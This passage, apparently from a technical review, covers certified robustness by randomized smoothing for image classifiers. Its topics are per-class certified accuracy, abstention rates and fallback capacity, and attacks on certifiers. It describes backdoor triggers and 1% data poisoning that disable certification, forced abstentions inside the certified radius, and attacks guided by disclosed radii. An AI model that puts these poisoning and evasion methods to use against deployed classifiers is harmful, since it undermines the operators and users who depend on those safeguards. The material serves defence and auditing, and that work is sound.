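All or nearly all of these gains come from the training, not the new radius formula. With two classes, or when every wrong label is harmful, the new formula certifies the same thing as the standard multi-class formula. On CIFAR-10, giving more weight to the examples whose misclassification is harmful achieves most of the gain. On HAM10k, the full method does much better than reweighting alone, but g still misses 59% of the malignant lesions before any attack.

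The overall accuracies in the table count every correct label with a radius above zero. They don't show whether the other nine CIFAR-10 classes lost protection at a radius of 0.5, so a developer who uses this kind of training should measure those classes too.

Moving the decision threshold is another way to protect one class. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) certifies only "unsafe" predictions, and counts an input as unsafe if its share of unsafe votes exceeds a threshold τ well below the usual 0.5. For ordinary Gaussian smoothing, the radius becomes σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ)), where p is the probability of an unsafe vote. At σ = 0.5, an input with p = 0.6 has a radius of 0.13 with τ = 0.5 and 0.77 with τ = 0.1. But lowering τ also makes it easier for a small change to get a harmless input flagged. A harmless input with 5% unsafe votes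 can withstand any change shorter than 0.82 with τ = 0.5, but a change of just over 0.18 may be enough to get it flagged with τ = 0.1.

The same reasoning applies to malware filters, where an attacker gains only if malware passes as harmless. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) reports that its smoothed classifier caught 99.75% of malware under a simulated attack and had an overall accuracy of 99.53%. These are test results rather than certified accuracies, but a malware filter's certified accuracy also needs to be broken down by class.

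### What to ask for

A reader should ask for the certified accuracy of each class at the radius the application needs, and for the number of test images in each class. If the system handles people's data, the reader should also ask for these figures for each relevant group, ideally within each class.

A certified rate for a single class is imprecise when it comes from few images. If a developer certifies none of 50 images in a class, the true rate could still be almost 6%. A rate of 20% measured on 50 images has a 95% margin of error of about 11 percentage points in each direction, compared with 2.5 points for 1,000 images. Cohen and colleagues' 500 ImageNet images average half an image per class, which is too few to break the results down by class. Even the full validation set has only 50 images per class, so a developer may have to combine classes.

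Small groups cause the same difficulty in medicine. The review *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) covers three skin cancer models with performance gaps between skin tones of 0.09, 0.11 and 0.15. The smaller group had only 207 cases, and none of the gaps was statistically significant. With a sample this small, failing to find a significant difference is not evidence that the groups are equally protected.

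If the developer reports only the worst class, the reader should ask whether they chose it and measured it on the same images. The lowest of many noisy figures is usually too low, so that class will tend to score higher on a second test even if nothing has changed. Certifying new images from that class gives a fair estimate.

With figures for each class, an operator can also adjust the overall result for the mix of classes they expect. In the first table, Cohen and colleagues' network has a certified accuracy of 23.4% overall and 2% in the worst class at a radius of 1.0. If that class made up half of an operator's inputs instead of a tenth, the overall figure would be about 14%.

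Testing a single radius takes little enough computation that a per-class breakdown can cover the whole CIFAR-10 test set. At a radius of 0.5, Voráček's betting method can test all 10,000 images, 1,000 from each class, with about as much computation as 53 ordinary certificates.

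## Planning for abstentions and disclosed radii

The certificate in the running example does not limit how often the deployed system fails to return a label. PREDICT abstains when the vote is too close, and a system that certifies each image it receives must also abstain when the radius is too small. The operator has to decide in advance how to handle abstentions, because an attacker may cause them on purpose. The operator also has to decide who may see the radii, since they can help an attacker.

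### How often PREDICT abstains

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues ran PREDICT on ordinary ImageNet images at σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001. It abstained on 12% of them with 100 noisy copies of each image, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. The rate falls because, with more votes, a smaller lead is enough to rule out chance.

The images on which PREDICT abstains are harder than average. With 100 copies, it labelled 65% of the images correctly and about 23% incorrectly. With 10,000 copies, it labelled 69% correctly and 30% incorrectly. Drawing more copies therefore gave labels to another 11% of the images, but most of those labels were wrong (roughly 7 percentage points, compared with 4 that were right).

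A system that accepts only certified labels abstains far more often. It would need another way to handle 30% of ordinary ImageNet images if it required a radius of 0.14, and 45% if it required 0.5, based on the rates that full smoothing achieved with a ResNet-50 in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*

*Robust Privacy* (2026) argues that developers who report radii must also report abstentions, because omitting abstentions overstates the guarantee. In its attack tests, however, the paper makes the classifier always return a label, so that an attack can't fail merely because the classifier abstained. A reader comparing two systems should check how many inputs received no label, as well as how many labels were right.

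### Choosing a fallback

Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, divide fallbacks into two groups. Some, such as a simpler and more robust model, hand-written rules or a fixed default, keep the system answering but give worse answers. Others, such as a slower certifier, a person or a refusal, preserve the quality of the answers but take more time or money, or reduce service.

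If the model abstains on a share a of inputs, the average quality of the answers is

(1 − a) · (quality of the model) + a · (quality of the fallback),

and the average cost per input is

(cost of the model) + a · (cost of the fallback).

The model always runs first, so each abstention adds the fallback's time to the model's. Lorenz and colleagues estimate that a person takes about a thousand times as long as a model to classify an input, so even a small rise in the abstention rate a can matter.

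Some fallbacks let an attacker benefit from forcing an abstention. If the system returns the base classifier's own label whenever PREDICT abstains, an attacker can force an abstention and then only has to fool the undefended base classifier. If a malware filter lets a file through when it abstains, an attacker can get malware through by forcing an abstention. Blocking the file is safer, but then an attacker who can alter other people's files can get those files blocked.

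An attacker can also target the choice of fallback. In learning-to-defer systems, a trained component decides whether a model or one of several experts should handle each query. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) describes attacks that alter a query so that it goes to the wrong expert, or to one the attacker has chosen. The attacker might profit if that expert earns money from each query.

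### Forced abstention inside the certified radius

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can make PREDICT abstain at a high rate without leaving the certified radius. The theorem guarantees only that A remains the most likely class. If a perturbation leaves A with just over half of the votes, g still returns A, but PREDICT can rarely confirm this from a sample, so it usually abstains.

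In the running example, after a perturbation of length d, the worst-case base classifier assigns label A to a share Φ((1.145 − d)/0.5) of the noisy copies. At d = 0.93, this share is about two thirds. With 100 copies, α = 0.001 and two classes, PREDICT returns a class only if it gets at least 67 votes, so it abstains about half the time. It abstains in about 2% of calls at d = 0.8 and about 85% at d = 1.0, although all three distances are inside the certified radius of 1.145.

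Forcing a wrong label takes a larger perturbation than forcing an abstention. With this base classifier, the image must move a distance of 1.36 before PREDICT returns the other class half the time. For any base classifier, an attacker who can force a wrong label can force an abstention with a smaller change. This is because vote shares change continuously as the image moves, so every path from an image that g labels A to one that it labels differently passes through a tie, where PREDICT almost always abstains.

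Requiring a certificate for each received image makes it even easier for an attacker to force an abstention. Ignoring sampling error, a perturbation of length d shortens the certified radius by at most d, and by exactly d for the worst-case classifier. If the system requires a radius of 0.5, an attacker may need to move the image in the running example by only 0.645. If it requires 1.0, 0.145 may be enough. A stricter requirement therefore increases the change needed to cause a wrong label but reduces the change needed to cause an abstention.

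### Certificates for a vote margin

Cohen and colleagues suggest proving a variant of their theorem that guarantees A a lead of some size, though they do not work it out. The formula follows from the worst-case vote share. To keep A's share at t or more, the perturbation can be no longer than

σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(t)).

Setting t to one half gives the ordinary radius. In *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) prove the underlying bound for the average of any score with a fixed minimum and maximum. A vote is the special case in which each noisy copy scores 0 or 1.

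The operator chooses t based on the abstention rate they can accept. With 100 copies per query, PREDICT abstains at most 1% of the time if A's true share is at least about 0.77. Φ⁻¹(0.77) is about 0.74, so the radius of the stricter certificate is 0.5 × (2.29 − 0.74), or about 0.78. The table repeats this calculation for larger samples.

| Noisy copies per query | Share of votes needed, two classes | Distance where the worst case abstains half the time | Radius with at most 1% abstentions |
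|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67% | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 55.3% | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| 10,000 | 51.7% | 1.12 | 1.11 |

An operator who publishes only the radius of 1.145 and answers queries with 100 copies therefore promises reliable service over a longer distance than the votes support. With 1,000 copies, the two radii differ by about 10%.

When a smoothed classifier takes a vote, a noisy copy that the network labels with 51% confidence counts the same as one it labels with 99%. Kumar and colleagues wanted to certify confidence, so their smoothed classifier averages the confidence scores instead. An operator who sends low-confidence inputs to a person could use their certificate to guarantee that small changes to an input will not push its confidence below the cutoff.

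They also show that the distribution of the scores is worth recording. Suppose the network gives class A a score of exactly 0.55 on every noisy copy, with σ = 0.5. Using only the average score, we can certify that it stays above one half within a radius of about 0.06, because the same average could come from half of the copies having much higher scores and losing them after a small shift. Using the full distribution, with 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, the certified radius is about 0.58. This certificate applies only to a system that averages scores, so it does not limit abstentions by PREDICT.

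A margin certificate does not prevent abstentions on a deliberately ambiguous picture that a stranger uploads.

### Backdoors that disable a certifier

Lorenz and colleagues studied an attacker who interferes with training so that certification fails whenever an input contains a trigger. In their experiments, the trigger was a small white square in the corner of the image. Accuracy and certified robustness look normal without the trigger, so the developer sees nothing wrong in testing.

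In the direct attack, the attacker trains the network to fail certification on images that contain the trigger, then supplies it to the victim. In the indirect attack, the attacker only adds training images that contain the trigger and have random labels, numbering 1% of the clean images. The network cannot learn a consistent label for such images, so its class scores end up too close together for certification.

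The table gives the share of test images with a certificate, whether or not the label was right.

| Dataset and attack | Largest change per pixel value | Certified without trigger | Certified with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, attacker trains the network | 0.05 | 94.1% | 0.0% |
| Digits, 1% poisoned data, ordinary training | 0.02 | 86.6% | 15.6% |
| Digits, 1% poisoned data, training for certificates | 0.02 | 97.2% | 33.8% |
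| Digits, 1% poisoned data, training for certificates | 0.05 | 94.8% | 93.6% |
| Traffic signs, 1% poisoned data, training for certificates | 0.01 | 73.5% | 32.2% |

According to the paper's summary, poisoning 1% of the data can reduce certified robustness by up to 95 percentage points. That drop comes from the first row, where the attacker controlled the whole training process. With poisoned data alone, the largest reported drop was about 85 points, from 88.3% to 3.5%. Even in the first row, the network labelled 98.6% of the triggered images correctly, so checking accuracy on them would not have revealed the backdoor.

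In the fourth row, the attack hardly reduced the number of certificates. But with this kind of training, average accuracy on triggered images was only 8.8%, so nearly all of those certificates must have been for wrong labels. An operator who monitored only the abstention rate would miss this.

Existing defences had little effect. Removing three quarters of the neurons in one layer raised the share of triggered digits that were certified from 15.6% to 38.0%. Two programs that look for backdoors found none, because they are designed to detect a trigger that pushes every image towards one class.

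### What carries over to smoothing

Lorenz and colleagues attacked certifiers that calculate bounds on the network's outputs layer by layer. They did not attack smoothing, though they think similar backdoors are likely to work against it.

The noise would probably not hide the trigger. A white square of 4 by 4 pixels in the black corner of a digit image has an L2 length of 4. At σ = 0.5, the noise along that direction has a standard deviation of only 0.5, so a network could easily detect the square in a noisy copy. The trigger is also more than twice as long as the largest radius that 100,000 copies can certify at this noise level, so neither an ordinary certificate nor a margin certificate covers it.

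Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020) showed in *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* that poisoned data can shrink smoothing radii. They altered CIFAR-10 training images of ships by at most 0.03 per pixel value and left the labels correct. They simulated how a developer would train on the images and searched for the changes that most reduced the average radius of clean ship images. The table gives results at σ = 0.25.

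| Training method | ACR for ships, clean data | ACR for ships, poisoned data | Correct and certified, clean data | Correct and certified, poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Gaussian | 0.52 | 0.06 | 86% | 27% |
| Salman and colleagues' adversarial training | 0.50 | 0.27 | 79% | 56% |
| MACER, which trains for larger radii | 0.59 | 0.38 | 84% | 72% |

Older poisoning attacks, designed against ordinary training, hardly reduced the accuracy of base classifiers trained with noise, so resistance to them is no evidence of resistance to this one. Mehra and colleagues also found that images designed against one of the three training methods reduced radii under the other two.

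This attack needs no trigger, so a developer who certifies clean test images class by class can see the damage. Damage from a backdoor would stay hidden until the attacker used the trigger. The two papers together make such a backdoor against smoothing plausible, but neither demonstrates one.

### Planning the fallback's capacity

Lorenz and colleagues conclude that the fallback must be able to handle the system's full load, even if clean tests suggest it will only receive occasional hard cases. In one of their examples, an inconspicuous sticker on a traffic sign triggers a backdoor, so every self-driving car that passes it has to hand control to the driver. In another, an attacker hides a trigger in a code library that many apps use, and the app store's malware detector sends all of those apps to human reviewers, who cannot keep up.

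Suppose a service receives 10,000 images a day and runs PREDICT on each with 100 noisy copies. If PREDICT abstains, the service runs it once more with 1,000 copies. If it abstains again, the service sends the image to a person, who can check 120 images an hour. The table uses the ImageNet abstention rates and assumes that the attacker's images make PREDICT abstain both times.

| Situation | Images needing a second vote | Network runs | Images sent to a person | Hours of checking |
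|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 1,200 | 2.2 million | 400 | 3 |
| Attacker targets 10% of images | 2,080 | 3.1 million | 1,360 | 11 |
| Attacker targets every image | 10,000 | 11 million | 10,000 | 83 |

Targeting a tenth of the images more than triples the human work but increases the computation by only 40%. An operator with one reviewer would fall behind on the first day. If the service can't hire enough people for the worst case, it needs a rule for the overflow, such as delaying or refusing uploads. A limit on abstentions per account would also stop one user from filling the queue.

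Many of the labels the second vote adds are likely to be wrong. With α = 0.001 for each call, the second vote also raises the limit on PREDICT's error probability to 0.002 per image.

The same calculation applies when full smoothing is the fallback for a faster, one-pass test, as in the combined method from *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* If an attacker made that test reject every image, a server sized for the average of 829 network runs per image would receive 2.4 times its planned load.

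### How certified radii can guide an attack

A certified radius shows an attacker which perturbations are too short to work. In the attack from *Et Tu Certifications*, Cullen and colleagues use this information in two stages:

1. While the image still has its original label, the attacker moves it in the direction that most reduces the gap between the two leading classes. Each step is slightly longer than needed to leave the certified balls found so far, since no point inside them can have a different label.
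2. Once the label changes, the attacker moves the image back towards the original. The altered image has a certified radius of its own, so a step shorter than that radius is sure to keep the wrong label. Repeating this step makes the perturbation shorter.

If f is a two-class linear classifier, the first stage can succeed immediately. The radius in the running example is then almost exactly the distance to the boundary, and a step about 5% longer than 1.145 crosses it.

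The table compares this attack with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that takes many fixed-size steps. Both target the smoothed classifier.

| Dataset and σ | Success, guided | Success, PGD | Median length, guided | Median length, PGD | Time, guided | Time, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 91% | 92% | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.5 s | 2.2 s |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 96% | 99% | 1.26 | 1.46 | 0.9 s | 2.2 s |
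| ImageNet, 0.5 | 63% | 82% | 1.14 | 2.05 | 4.5 s | 51 s |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 52% | 91% | 1.43 | 3.42 | 5.2 s | 50 s |

On CIFAR-10, where the success rates are similar, the guided attack's perturbations were 10% to 14% shorter. The gap on ImageNet is larger but harder to interpret, because each median covers only the images on which that attack succeeded. PGD succeeded on many more images, probably including harder ones. In a fairer, image-by-image comparison of the attacks tested on ImageNet, the guided one found the shortest perturbation for 84% of the images compared at σ = 0.5 and 63% at σ = 1.0.

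At σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the guided attack's perturbations were typically 56% longer than the certified radius. The certificates helped the attacker search outside that radius, where their guarantee does not apply.

The experiments also do not isolate how much the radii help the attacker. An attacker who has found an altered image that gets a wrong label can shorten the perturbation without the radii, by binary search along the line between the original and altered images. About ten tests locate the boundary on that line to within a thousandth of its length. A comparison with PGD followed by this search would show how much the certificates contribute.

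### Who should see the radii

Cullen and colleagues advise treating certificates as highly confidential. Hiding only the radius would achieve little, because anyone who knows σ and the vote shares can calculate it. Even an attacker who has to guess σ can benefit. In some experiments, a guess 50% too high still led to shorter perturbations. They therefore recommend releasing only the predicted class. Cullen and colleagues also say in *Position* that only people with trusted access to the model should see certificates.

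This advice helps only against attackers who don't have the network. Anyone with the weights and σ can run CERTIFY themselves. The attackers in the smoothing experiments could calculate gradients through the model, so secrecy would not have stopped them. Cullen and colleagues argue that an attack takes more effort when the radii are secret, which is plausible for a model behind an online service. They accept that an outsider could train a substitute network and attack that instead, and they leave how well secrecy works to future research.

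Labels alone can also reveal how the votes split. If a service returns "no answer" when PREDICT abstains, an attacker can submit the same image many times and count the abstentions. When PREDICT uses 100 noisy copies per query, an abstention rate of one half means that the leading class has about two thirds of the votes in a two-class contest. Limiting repeated queries slows the attacker down.

Secrecy makes auditing harder, because auditors need results for individual images as well as summary figures. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* tests a model with canaries, which are examples planted in the training data. When canaries made up 1% of the data, overall robustness under smoothing changed only modestly, but the average certified radius was 0.061 on the canaries and 0.449 on regular examples. An auditor who saw only the overall figure could have missed the weakness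 on the canaries. In *Position*, Cullen and colleagues themselves call for open code that others can audit, and suggest that recording certificates may be enough to satisfy auditors of smaller organisations.

Attackers and auditors benefit from different information, so these needs conflict less than they seem to. The guided attack needs the radius at the image under attack and at each altered version of it, so the main danger is a live service that returns a radius with every answer. Certified accuracy curves, even per-class ones, don't reveal the radius for any particular image. An operator can publish the curves, abstention rates, σ, α and certification code, while returning only a label or an abstention to ordinary users. It can give auditors the votes, seeds and radii for individual test images under a confidentiality agreement. Publishing σ helps attackers somewhat, but readers need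 it to check the radii and compare the system with others.
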